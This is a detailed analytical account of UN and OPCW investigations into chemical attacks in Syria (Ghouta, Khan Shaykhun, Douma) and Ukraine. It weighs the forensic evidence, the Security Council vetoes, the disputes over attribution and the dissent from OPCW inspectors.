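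Results from the 30 environmental samples differed sharply between the two areas. In Zamalka and Ein Tarma, one laboratory found intact sarin in all 17 samples. The other found it in ten and breakdown products or by-products in the remaining seven. In Moadamiyah, neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 samples, and only five contained a related chemical. The inspectors never found the warhead there, which may be part of the reason. The evidence for sarin in Moadamiyah therefore comes mainly from the survivors' blood, which was positive in all 15 samples at one laboratory and in 14 at the other. Laboratory contamination is unlikely to explain the positive results, because both laboratories reported no sarin in the blanks.

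The inspectors also found two kinds of rocket. The one in Moadamiyah matched the M14, a 140 mm artillery rocket. First Draft's *Piecing together open source evidence from the Syrian Sarin attacks* describes how outsiders made the same identification from video of the inspection. The rockets in the east were 330 mm wide, with a crude cylindrical warhead that could hold about 56 litres. The attack came in the cool hours before dawn, when heavy gas stays near the ground and sinks into the basements where people shelter from shelling.

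On 16 September the UN published the team's report, which found "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had carried sarin. Ban told reporters that it was "for others to decide" whether to determine responsibility, according to UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria*.

### Washington and London decide first

Britain and the United States had already blamed the Syrian government. On 29 August Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the government was responsible, with high confidence in everything except the motive for such a large attack then. A day later the U.S. Government reached the same conclusion with "high confidence". It cited satellite detections of rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first reports on social media, and an intercepted conversation in which a senior official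 confirmed the attack and worried that UN inspectors would find evidence.

Neither government published the underlying intelligence, and their death tolls differed widely, with at least 350 in the British assessment and 1,429 in the American one. Sellström would say only that hundreds of deaths would not surprise him. Arms Control Wonk's *Disappointing Syria Documents* (2013) held a Syrian unit probably responsible and favoured a limited strike, but criticised both leaders for failing to make a compelling case to the public. The House of Commons voted down the government's motion on military action the same day the British assessment appeared. Kenneth Clarke, a cabinet minister, attributed the defeat to the "trauma" of Iraq.

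Kerry argued that there was no reason to wait for the inspectors because, under its own mandate, the UN "can't tell us anything that we haven't shared with you ...". He was wrong, because the team's measurements soon gave outsiders their best way to test the American account.

### From compass bearings to blame

At two of the five impact sites, the inspectors could work out the direction a rocket had come from. In Moadamiyah, they drew a line from the crater back through a hole the rocket had torn in a screen of plants. The line pointed to a bearing of 35 degrees, roughly north-east. In Ein Tarma, the rocket's motor was lodged in soft earth, unbent and undisturbed, and pointed back along a bearing of 285 degrees, a little north of west.

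The inspectors published these numbers without comment. Human Rights Watch (2013), which had blamed government forces six days before the UN report came out, drew both lines on a map. The lines crossed at a base of the Republican Guard's 104th Brigade, north of central Damascus. The base was about 9.5 kilometres from Moadamiyah, just inside the M14's maximum range of 9.8 kilometres. It was 9.6 kilometres from Ein Tarma, but nobody then knew how far the 330 mm rocket could fly. Human Rights Watch called the result "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. The New York Times published a similar analysis, and American, British and French officials said the report proved the Syrian government's guilt.

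The bearing did not show how far the eastern rocket had flown, and its range turned out to be short. Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, counted at least 12 such munitions in Zamalka and calculated that drag from the bulky warhead limited the rocket's range to about two kilometres (Lloyd and Postol, 2014, *How Intelligent is U.S. Intelligence?*). Sellström called that "a good estimate" (Drechsel, 2014, *Bad intelligence*). A New York Times article, reposted by TRANSCEND as *New Study Refines View of Sarin Attack in Syria*, gave a maximum of 2.5 to 3.5 kilometres, depending on the motor. Even 3.5 kilometres is little more than a third of the distance to the base.

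The eastern rockets therefore could not have come from the base. The western one could have, but a single line fits any launch point along it within range. That line was also uncertain, because the inspectors had found that the rocket struck a neighbouring building before it reached the terrace, which could have deflected it. However, a second impact site lay 65 metres away in almost exactly the same direction, as one would expect if both rockets had come from one launcher.

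Kerry had told the Senate that the opposition could not have mounted such a strike "from the heart of regime territory", which Lloyd and Postol placed five to ten kilometres from the impact area. Their calculation refuted that part of the American account, but they did not claim that it cleared the army. Government troops could have brought a launcher closer to the front line. Settling the matter would have required establishing who held the ground two or three kilometres north-west of the impact sites that night, which the UN team had no mandate to do.

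### Russia's case and Hersh's

President Vladimir Putin accepted that someone had used gas, but argued in the New York Times four days before the UN report came out that the opposition had done it "to provoke intervention by their powerful foreign patrons". The timing of the attack made this somewhat plausible. A Kurdish party leader, Saleh Muslim, said that Syria's government was "not so stupid" as to use chemical weapons five kilometres from the UN inspectors. American analysts replied that the army had failed for months to clear these suburbs by conventional means.

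Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the report "one-sided". At the Security Council, the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, asked how well made the rockets were and how the inspectors knew that their patients had been in Ghouta during the attack. *UN Says Chemical Arms Report on Syria Attack 'Indisputable'* (The Moscow Times, 2013) quotes diplomats who said Sellström answered without difficulty. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said Sellström had found none of the characteristics of improvised weapons. Six months later Sellström was less definite, saying that people referred to the rockets as improvised and that their origin was unclear. Postol thought a modest machine shop could have built the 330 mm model. The evidence on the M14 was better, because Human Rights Watch found records showing that the Syrian government had bought rockets of that type.

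The inspectors had raised the possibility of tampering. People had walked over the sites before the inspection, and some arrived during it carrying other suspected munitions, a sign that evidence was "being moved and possibly manipulated". In the London Review of Books, the American journalist Seymour Hersh stressed that rebels had controlled the inspectors' access. These concerns are good reason to distrust loose fragments, but they cast little doubt on the positive blood tests or the motor buried in Ein Tarma.

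Hersh mainly accused the White House of having "cherry-picked" its intelligence. Unnamed officials told him that, according to American agencies, the jihadist al-Nusra Front could make sarin, and sensors near Syria's chemical weapons sites had detected no movement before the attack. Hersh also noted, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed, that Washington had pieced together the alleged preparations from communications searched after the attack. This weakened the impression that the United States had watched the attack unfold, but intelligence recovered late can still be accurate. Just Security pointed out that Hersh never mentioned the most incriminating item, reported calls in which a Syrian defence official demanded answers from a chemical weapons unit. Outsiders could not check the calls or Hersh's sources.

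One laboratory found hexamine, which can be used as an additive in sarin, in many of the samples. This was a possible clue to who made the sarin, because Syria later declared a stock of about 80 tons of hexamine. But hexamine can also come from explosives, and the laboratory found it on apartment floors in Moadamiyah where there was no trace of sarin. Sellström would not treat it as proof. The team never had a chance to compare the Ghouta sarin with Syria's official stocks.

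### The other allegations

By December, governments had reported 16 incidents to Ban. The team judged nine too poorly supported to pursue and graded its findings on the other seven.

| Incident in 2013 | Reported by | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August | Many governments | Rockets, soil, blood and urine | "Clear and convincing evidence" |
| Khan al-Assal, 19 March | Syria, then France, Britain and the US | Interviews and hospital records | "Credible information" supporting the allegation, not independently verified |
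| Jobar, 24 August | Syria | Soldiers' blood | "Probable use" |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | Britain and France | Organs from an autopsy | Evidence that "suggests" use |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Syria | Soldiers' blood, drawn by the government | Evidence that "suggests" use |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Syria | All blood samples negative | Not corroborated |
| Sheik Maqsood, 13 April | US | None obtained | Not corroborated |

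The blood tests also showed that evidence of sarin can disappear within weeks. Five weeks after the Jobar incident, one of four soldiers still tested positive. At Ashrafiah Sahnaya, the five samples the government said it had drawn on the day of the incident tested positive, but those the inspectors took a month later tested negative. The team used DNA to confirm that the government's samples came from the right soldiers, but DNA cannot show when blood was drawn or what happened to it afterwards. The team could not check environmental samples this way. It declined to rely on Russian samples from Khan al-Assal and French ones from Saraqueb, both reportedly positive for sarin, because it could not verify their chain of custody.

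Findings from Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya gave some support to Syria's claim that its own troops had also been gassed, though the team could not link the soldiers' exposure to the alleged attacks. The site of the Khan al-Assal incident, which had brought the inspectors to Syria, remained too dangerous to visit. They could not interview survivors until six months after the incident, when soil samples would have proved almost nothing. Syria had probably lost the best evidence for its own accusation by refusing for so long to widen the investigation.

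### Syria joins the Convention

President Barack Obama asked Congress on 31 August to approve a military strike. On 9 September Kerry said that Syria could avoid one by surrendering its chemical weapons, and within hours Russia urged Syria to do so. Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, the same day the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy its stockpile.

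In the United Nations' *Press Conference on Mission to Investigate Alleged Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2013), Kane credited the investigation with compelling Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. President Bashar al-Assad credited Russia and denied that American threats had mattered. The timing weakens Kane's claim, because Syria acceded two days before the UN published its findings. Assad's denial is hard to believe, since Syria gave up the weapons only once an American strike looked likely. Kane also said that governments could mandate another mission to establish responsibility, and in 2015 the Security Council created one for later attacks in Syria.

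## Syria, 2015–2018: the fight over who may assign blame

Gas attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the later ones involved chlorine, which is too useful in industry and water treatment for any treaty to abolish. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which confirmed that chlorine had been used as a weapon in three Syrian villages. Like the Ghouta team, it had no mandate to say who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), to do that. The JIM blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two before Russia vetoed its renewal. Western governments then moved the work to the OPCW in The Hague, where no state has a veto.

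### Russia votes for attribution

The Security Council passed Resolution 2235 on 7 August 2015 by 15 votes to none. The resolution gave the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) a year to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the individuals, groups or governments behind any chemical attack that the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) considered certain or likely (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)*, 2015).

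The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, gave reasons for the vote that Western diplomats could also have given. The UN Security Council's meeting record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2015), shows that he accepted the FFM's confirmation that chlorine had been used. He said it was still unclear who had used it, partly because no existing body had a mandate to find out, and that politicians had used propaganda in place of an answer.

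It was already clear that the Syrian government was probably responsible. At the same meeting, the American ambassador cited 32 witnesses who had seen or heard helicopters just before the attacks, and the French delegate said that only one party to the war had helicopters. Syria's ambassador denied that the army had ever used chemical weapons and complained that earlier missions had relied on false testimony and worked from outside the country. Russia later made similar complaints about the JIM.

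### The first nine cases

A panel of three led the JIM, which began full operations in November 2015. It could not compel evidence, and the fighting kept it away from the attack sites. It worked from more than 200 interview transcripts, 450 videos and 8,500 pages of documents. In each case it tried to establish the same facts, including the time, the weather, the munition, how it was delivered and the victims' symptoms.

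By October 2016, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had reached a conclusion in four of its nine cases, according to its *Fourth report* (2016). It found that Syrian military helicopters had dropped barrel bombs that released toxic chemicals on Talmenes in April 2014 and on Qmenas and Sarmin in March 2015. It also found that Islamic State had fired shells containing sulfur mustard, a blister agent, at Marea in August 2015.

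The panel left the other five cases open. At Kafr Zita it knew that government aircraft had struck the area on 18 April 2014, but someone had removed the remains of the bomb. It could not rule out that a conventional weapon had hit chemicals already on the ground. This caution counts against Russia's later charge that the JIM had spent two years "rubber-stamping" accusations.

Syria told the JIM that it had no flight plans for the helicopters. Then, in October 2016, it commented on the panel's findings and mentioned that a national committee had reviewed those flight plans. The JIM asked which units had supplied the plans. A year later, it still had not received the results of the committee's investigation.

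The Council extended the JIM for a second year in November 2016, again unanimously, but did not act on the findings. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syrians and companies linked to the chemical weapons programme.

### Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017, sarin poisoned many people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. Three days later, before any international investigation, the United States fired cruise missiles at Syria's Shayrat airbase. Both sides accepted that the chemical was sarin or something very like it, and the OPCW (2017) noted that Syria itself had submitted evidence from the attack. The two sides disagreed over whether the sarin came from a Syrian bomb or from an explosive device that someone had placed on the ground.

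The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes how investigators tested whether an aerial bomb or a device on the ground had made the crater. Forensic institutes studied pictures of the crater and concluded that a heavy object moving at high speed had most likely made it. Fragments in the crater looked like pieces of a thin-walled aerial bomb. A device on the ground would have done more damage to the surroundings, though the experts could not completely rule one out.

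The chemical evidence was better than anything available after Ghouta. The JIM commissioned a study of methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), an ingredient in Syria's sarin. The study found that the DF used to make the Khan Shaykhun sarin had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile. The panel added that this finding concerned the DF's origin, not who had released the sarin.

The evidence about the aircraft was less clear. Authenticated videos showed four plumes over Khan Shaykhun between 06:42 and 06:52, and the JIM concluded that a Syrian aircraft had been nearby. The government had announced in April that its air force bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday. An air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

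On 26 October 2017 the panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. In the same report it blamed Islamic State for mustard attacks on the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016, largely because the mortar shells had a range of only one to two kilometres and had come from the direction of the group's positions.

Russia objected that nobody from the JIM had gone to Khan Shaykhun, and that the team that visited the Shayrat airbase had taken no samples. The panel had good reasons not to visit the town, since a listed terrorist group controlled it and someone had filled the crater with concrete. It defended the lack of samples from the airbase by arguing that a single chemical bomb would leave little to find. But a positive result would have been powerful evidence, and the team was already there. Russia also pointed to hospital records that appeared to show 57 patients admitted before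 the attack. The JIM had disclosed this itself, but had not established whether the cause was staging or poor record-keeping in overwhelmed hospitals. It judged that such irregularities did not undermine its other evidence.

### The vetoes

The United States put a one-year renewal to the vote on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due. Churkin's successor, Vassily Nebenzia, proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read the report first. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that the Council rejected the delay by eight votes to four, and Russia then vetoed the renewal.

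Nebenzia's request was reasonable in itself, since the mandate had more than three weeks left. Britain replied that tying the JIM's survival to its findings was the real politicisation. Uruguay recalled that the late renewal in 2016 had halted the JIM's work for six months.

By mid-November everyone had the report, and positions had hardened. On the 16th Russia vetoed another American draft, and the Council voted down a rival text from Russia and China, submitted by Bolivia. Japan then proposed a 30-day extension, during which the Secretary-General would suggest reforms that reflected members' views. In the debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said Japan had copied this provision almost word for word from Russia's draft. Nebenzia answered that members' views were "diametrically opposed", which made the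 Secretary-General's task impossible, and that the JIM's leaders had disgraced themselves with a "fictitious investigation" of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed Japan's draft, and the JIM expired at midnight.

Like Syria's allies, Egypt criticized the JIM's methods and wanted site visits and prompt sampling, but it voted for Japan's draft. If Russia's aim was to reform the JIM, it had little to lose by letting it run another 30 days. Nebenzia blamed the Western powers for the JIM's closure because they had voted against the Russian-Chinese text. But that text won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even with American, British and French support.

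The Council tried again after the attack on Douma in April 2018. The American draft would have let a new panel name the culprits. JURIST's *UN Security Council rejects three proposed resolutions on the crisis in Syria* (2018) reports that Russia's draft would have left accountability to the Council. Russia could point to the UN Charter, which gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, but in practice the draft would also have let Russia veto any finding against Syria, its ally.

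| Date | Sponsor | Purpose of the draft | For–against–abstaining | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Britain, France, US | Sanctions over the JIM's first findings | 9–3–3 | Russian and Chinese vetoes |
| 12 April 2017 | Britain, France, US | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack; make Syria hand over flight logs | 10–2–3 | Russian veto |
| 24 October 2017 | US | Renew the JIM for a year | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
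| 16 November 2017 | US | Renew the JIM for a year | 11–2–2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Bolivia, for Russia and China | Renew the JIM with changes to its methods | 4–7–4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Japan | Extend the JIM by 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russian veto |
| 10 April 2018 | US and eight others | New panel with power to name those responsible | 12–2–1 | Russian veto |
| 10 April 2018 | Russia | New panel; the Council assigns responsibility | 6–7–2 | Too few votes |
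| 10 April 2018 | Russia | Support an FFM visit to Douma | 5–4–6 | Too few votes |
| 14 April 2018 | Russia | Condemn the American, British and French air strikes | 3–8–4 | Too few votes |

### The vote in The Hague

Britain led a group of states that called a special session of the OPCW's Conference in June 2018. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it cannot, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which a proposal needs a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, not counting abstentions. On 27 June, 82 states voted for the British-led proposal, more than the 71 it needed, and 24 voted against, including Russia, Syria and Iran.

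The decision instructed the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered cases in which the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the JIM had not issued a report. The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which started work in June 2019.

Russia and its supporters argued that the Conference had no right to let the secretariat assign blame. The Convention gives the secretariat the tasks of inspecting, verifying and advising, and does not mention naming culprits. They argued that adding this power required a treaty amendment, which a single member can block. They also argued that blaming a government for a chemical attack prepares the ground for sanctions or force, which only the Security Council may decide on, and that a majority in a technical organisation was therefore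 usurping the Council's role.

The other side's best reply rests on Article VIII of the Convention, which makes the Conference the OPCW's "principal organ", requires it to "review compliance" and requires the secretariat to carry out functions "delegated to it by the Conference". The Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons if it may not ask who used them. The UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. The IIT also has narrower powers than the objection implies. It cannot decide that a state has broken the Convention or that an individual is criminally liable (OPCW, 2026). It sends its reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

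The text favours the majority, but Russia and its supporters never accepted the result. When the team's head came to the Security Council in 2023, several members objected to his presence and questioned his team's credibility, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

### What the IIT has found

The IIT has issued five reports, each to the "reasonable grounds" standard.

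| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force; sarin on two days, chlorine on 25 March |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force; chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force; chlorine |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State; sulfur mustard |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force; chlorine |

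President Assad's government refused to cooperate with the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). It dismissed the team's Saraqib report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. After Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the IIT full access to the country and to documents for its fifth investigation. The team concluded that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, injuring at least 35 people. It also examined the cylinder's corrosion, paint and brass valve for signs of staging.

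The new government has an obvious interest in findings against Assad, so its help deserves some caution. But the IIT had already attributed five attacks to Assad's forces without that help, and the OPCW had held the Kafr Zeita cylinder since April 2017. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared. The weapons contradict the old government's claim to have given up its whole arsenal, though they do not show who carried out any particular attack.

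### The General Assembly's evidence archive

On 21 December 2016, before the JIM closed, the UN General Assembly found another way around the veto by voting 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares case files for prosecutors. Its remit goes well beyond chemical weapons. Russia argued that the Assembly, too, had exceeded its powers.

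The IIIM was less useful to governments that wanted a quick public answer after an attack, because it builds files for courts and does not issue verdicts of its own. But a court that uses its files can convict someone, which neither the JIM nor the IIT could do. The June 2018 decision requires the OPCW to pass its information to the IIIM.

### Ukraine: a chemical without a culprit

The IIT's mandate covers only Syria. For the war in Ukraine, the OPCW has used "technical assistance visits", in which experts help a member state that asks for an evaluation. In its first report on Ukraine, the OPCW (2024) found CS, a tear gas, in a grenade and a soil sample from a trench near the front line. Police may use CS against rioters, but the Convention bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine had collected the samples itself. The OPCW team concluded from documents and witness accounts that the chain of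 custody was intact, and two designated laboratories analysed the samples separately.

A second report, in February 2025, covered three incidents from the previous October. The OPCW (2025) found CS or related compounds in every grenade Ukraine had recovered from dugouts, and in soil and vegetation. A third report followed in June. The reports on the first two visits did not identify who had used the chemicals. The Moscow Times (2025) noted that Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using chemical weapons. The grenades were found in Ukrainian positions facing Russian troops, which supports Ukraine's account, but the laboratory results cannot show who threw them.

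Russia says it has reported Ukrainian attacks just as actively. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026) cites a Russian official's count of about 40 notes to the OPCW in three years. Sputnik's *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026) reports that Russia has also requested its own visit under Article VIII(38)(e), the treaty provision Ukraine used. Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, hopes experts will come in 2027 but acknowledges that the two sides still have organisational and technical matters to settle.

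Tarabrin blames Western pressure for the delay. In Vesti's *Постпред России*, he predicted that the experts would "inevitably" obtain data confirming Ukrainian use of chemical weapons. If their visit is like those to Ukraine, they could confirm that Russia's samples contain a toxic chemical but would not say that Ukraine had used it.

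## Douma, 2018–2023: an investigation disputed from within

On the evening of 7 April 2018, 43 people died at an apartment building in Douma, the last rebel-held town in Eastern Ghouta, while Syrian forces were bombarding it. Witnesses found a yellow gas cylinder on the roof and another on a bed in a building a few streets away. The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) reported in 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine as a weapon, and in 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) attributed the attack to a Syrian helicopter. Between the two reports, two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case accused the organisation of leaving out evidence against its finding. Governments argued over whether there had been a chemical attack at Douma at all, whereas after Khan Shaykhun they had argued over who released the sarin.

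### Two weeks to reach the building

Jaysh al-Islam, the rebel group that held Douma, negotiated its surrender the morning after the attack. Russian officers visited the building on 9 April, and Russia announced the same day that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons. Syria asked for the FFM on 10 April. The United States, Britain and France launched air strikes on a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs in the early hours of 14 April, before any inspector had reached the attack site. The FFM entered Syria later that day.

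Inspectors could not enter Douma for another week. The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) explains that Syrian, Russian and UN security officials considered the town too dangerous because of mines and possible gunmen. On 18 April, a UN security team scouting the sites came under fire, and a grenade exploded at the building where people had died. The inspectors arrived on 21 April, protected by Russian military police.

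By then someone had disturbed the scene. The OPCW (2023) compared photographs from different days and found that the cylinder on the roof had turned on its axis and that most of the metal frame beside it was gone. Residents had also buried the dead. The OPCW considered exhuming them, and Syria replied with conditions. The OPCW then dropped the idea because so much time had passed. The inspectors therefore had no autopsies or samples from the bodies, and all later arguments about symptoms relied on videos and people's memories.

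### "Likely molecular chlorine"

The FFM gathered 129 samples and sent 44 to designated laboratories. The laboratories found no nerve agent in the environmental samples or in survivors' blood. Early reports had suggested a nerve agent, but Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) found no basis for them beyond the victims' symptoms.

Chlorine gas is so reactive that it disappears within hours, so chemists look for the compounds it leaves behind. The laboratories found two such compounds in wood. Bornyl chloride forms when hydrogen chloride, a breakdown product of chlorine, reacts with a substance in conifers. Trichlorophenol forms when reactive chlorine combines with phenols, which wood also contains. Neither proves that chlorine gas was present, since hydrochloric acid can also produce bornyl chloride and household bleach can produce trichlorophenol.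 The FFM acknowledged both possibilities but favoured gas, partly because metal objects throughout the bedroom had corroded and nothing at either site looked bleached.

Inspectors interviewed 39 witnesses, 13 of them in Damascus. Survivors and rescuers described a strong smell and sudden breathing trouble, but some hospital staff said the patients had not looked like victims of a chemical attack. The FFM judged that the symptoms indicated an inhaled irritant or poison, but it could not link them to a specific chemical. Outside engineers told the FFM that the damage was consistent with the cylinders having made the holes in both roofs.

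The FFM's conclusion had three steps, each a little less certain than the last. There were "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained "reactive chlorine", a term that includes bleach, and was "likely molecular chlorine", meaning chlorine gas. The report called it "possible" that the gas had come from the cylinders. Governments did not always keep these distinctions. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Result of the OPCW investigation* (2023) claimed the FFM had ascertained that chlorine gas had "definitely been used".

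The FFM had no mandate to name a culprit, but its engineering findings came close to identifying one. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* pointed out that the government had aircraft and no armed group in Syria did.

### What the dissenting inspectors argued

Ian Henderson, a veteran OPCW inspector and engineer who had helped with the work in Douma, wrote his own assessment of the cylinders in February 2019, which leaked in May. Henderson found "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they had fallen from an aircraft. He did not say who might have placed them, but rebels controlled the town on the night of the alleged attack.

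In Henderson's simulations, a cylinder falling on the roof went straight through the concrete, but the real one had come to rest with its nose in the hole. The hole's scorch marks and splayed steel bars looked to him more like damage from a mortar or artillery shell. He could find no way for the dented cylinder found in the bedroom to have passed through the ceiling with its valve intact, or to have bounced sideways onto the bed.

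A second inspector, a chemist, had objected months earlier. In June 2018 the team drafted a long interim report, which officials cut down to the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident* (2018). In an email to management on 22 June, which leaked the following year, the chemist complained that the edited text misrepresented the facts. The text said chlorine or a similar chemical had probably come from the cylinders, but according to the chemist, the samples showed only contact with something that contained reactive chlorine, possibly bleach. The text also described the levels of chlorinated compounds as high, when some were as low as one or two parts per billion.

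The editors had also removed a discussion of the victims' symptoms. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists told team members in early June that the symptoms did not match chlorine poisoning. Videos showed bodies lying close together, with thick foam around their mouths, as though people had collapsed within moments. Chlorine stings at low concentrations, so people normally try to escape it. The fluid it produces in the lungs also usually takes hours to build up. The final report did not mention this consultation.

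Both inspectors said that the OPCW had shut out dissent. In January 2020 Henderson spoke by video to an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia had convened. He said that the final report reversed what the inspectors who went to Douma had believed by mid-2018. He also said that managers had given the work to a new "core team", and that only one of its members, a paramedic, had been to the town.

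The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission*, written by outside critics, inferred from the report's shortcomings and missing signature that the mission's team leader had not written it. It also accused the OPCW of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a final report within 30 days and gives the Director-General no power to interfere once inspectors have left. This legal argument is weak, because those rules govern a formal investigation of alleged use, and the FFM was an ad hoc mission with its own terms of reference. The note's complaint about the Executive Council, which in March 2019 voted down a proposal for the whole team to brief it on the report, is harder to dismiss.

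### The OPCW's reply

The chemist's email had some effect. The interim report that the OPCW (2018) published on 6 July listed the chlorinated compounds but no longer said that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders.

The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, stood by the final report. He said that Henderson's assessment bore on who was responsible, which the FFM was not allowed to address, and that Henderson should submit it to the new IIT. This is hard to reconcile with the final report, in which the FFM had used outside engineers to answer much the same question, namely whether the cylinders had made the holes.

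Arias also ordered an inquiry into the leaks, which reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. It said Henderson had assisted the FFM without being a member, a description he disputes. The chemist had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Arias said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and that they had incomplete information. His claim about incomplete information has some basis, since the second batch of laboratory results did not arrive until February 2019.

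However, the inquiry was about confidentiality and did not examine whether a cylinder could have landed on the bed, or why the toxicologists' advice had disappeared. The OPCW (2019) had published written answers to technical questions from Syria and Russia, so it was more willing to argue publicly with governments than with its own inspectors. Neither inspector explained how 43 people had died, which was a large gap in their own account.

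### The second investigation

The IIT, set up under the June 2018 vote in The Hague, worked on Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. It reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and consulted ten outside experts. Syria did not let it visit the sites. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed both cylinders, which it had promised to store securely.

Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western help. They argued that the government had no military or political reason to use gas. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister spoke of "irrefutable evidence" of staging. The IIT asked Syria for evidence in December 2021 and Russia in January 2022. Syria did not reply, and Russia replied that the team had no legal basis.

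Motive does not obviously support the Syrian and Russian account. Talks with Jaysh al-Islam had collapsed on 6 April, and the group agreed to surrender a few hours after the attack. People with knowledge of the talks told the OPCW that the gas had played a key role in that decision. If the rebels had staged an attack to bring in Western forces, it would be odd for them to give up the town before anyone could respond.

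The IIT tested several versions of the staging hypothesis. In one, rebels brought in bodies and splashed bleach around. In others, they carried the cylinders upstairs or threw them from a taller building.

### Could it have been bleach?

The IIT's best new chemical evidence was tetrachlorophenol, which is trichlorophenol with one more chlorine atom. According to the team's chemist, adding that atom requires a high concentration of chlorine gas, and no published study has shown that bleach can do it. Laboratories found the compound on a pillow cover and in wall paint from the bedroom, and in concrete from the room below the roof cylinder. It also occurs as an impurity in an old wood preservative, but the samples contained none of the preservative's main ingredient.

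The distribution of the compounds also suggested exposure to a gas. Concrete near the roof cylinder contained the more heavily chlorinated phenols, while a sample from across the street contained only the lighter ones. A control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance had none at reportable levels. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again to see how much more they could react. Trichlorophenol rose a hundredfold in the least affected pieces but only fivefold in the most affected, where much of the material that forms it had already reacted. At the apartment building, the most affected pieces came from floor level, where a heavy gas would collect.

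This answers the bleach objection well, because to fake the results someone would have had to treat walls, wood and bedding with different strengths of bleach without knowing what inspectors would sample. The IIT only partly answers the chemist's complaint about trace quantities, because it describes relative levels but does not give the concentrations.

The chemical evidence has two weak points. An unnamed third party collected the concrete from below the roof cylinder, and an OPCW laboratory did not analyse it until late July 2018, although the IIT says it reconstructed the chain of custody. The FFM also found tetrachlorophenol and several pesticides in a tunnel where no cylinder had fallen, near the hospital. The IIT's chapter on chemistry does not discuss that result. The bedroom samples, which inspectors took themselves, are better evidence.

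By then, few governments defended the bleach theory. Russia had written in 2019 that it did not contest that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and Syria called them "two chlorine cylinders" when it reported their destruction.

But the chemical evidence cannot rule out every kind of staging. If rebels had carried a full cylinder to the roof and broken the valve, they would have left genuine traces of chlorine without needing to know any chemistry, and they would also have gassed the families sheltering below. Only the engineering evidence can rule out this scenario.

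### How the victims died

A toxicologist new to the case studied anonymised accounts from 55 people. Two teams separately modelled how chlorine would have spread through the building. In every simulation, the gas reached lethal levels on the second floor within 60 seconds and on all floors within three minutes. The IIT put the concentration at 1,000 parts per million or more, and concentrations above 400 kill within minutes. At such levels, symptoms would not have taken hours to develop, and people would not have had time to walk out.

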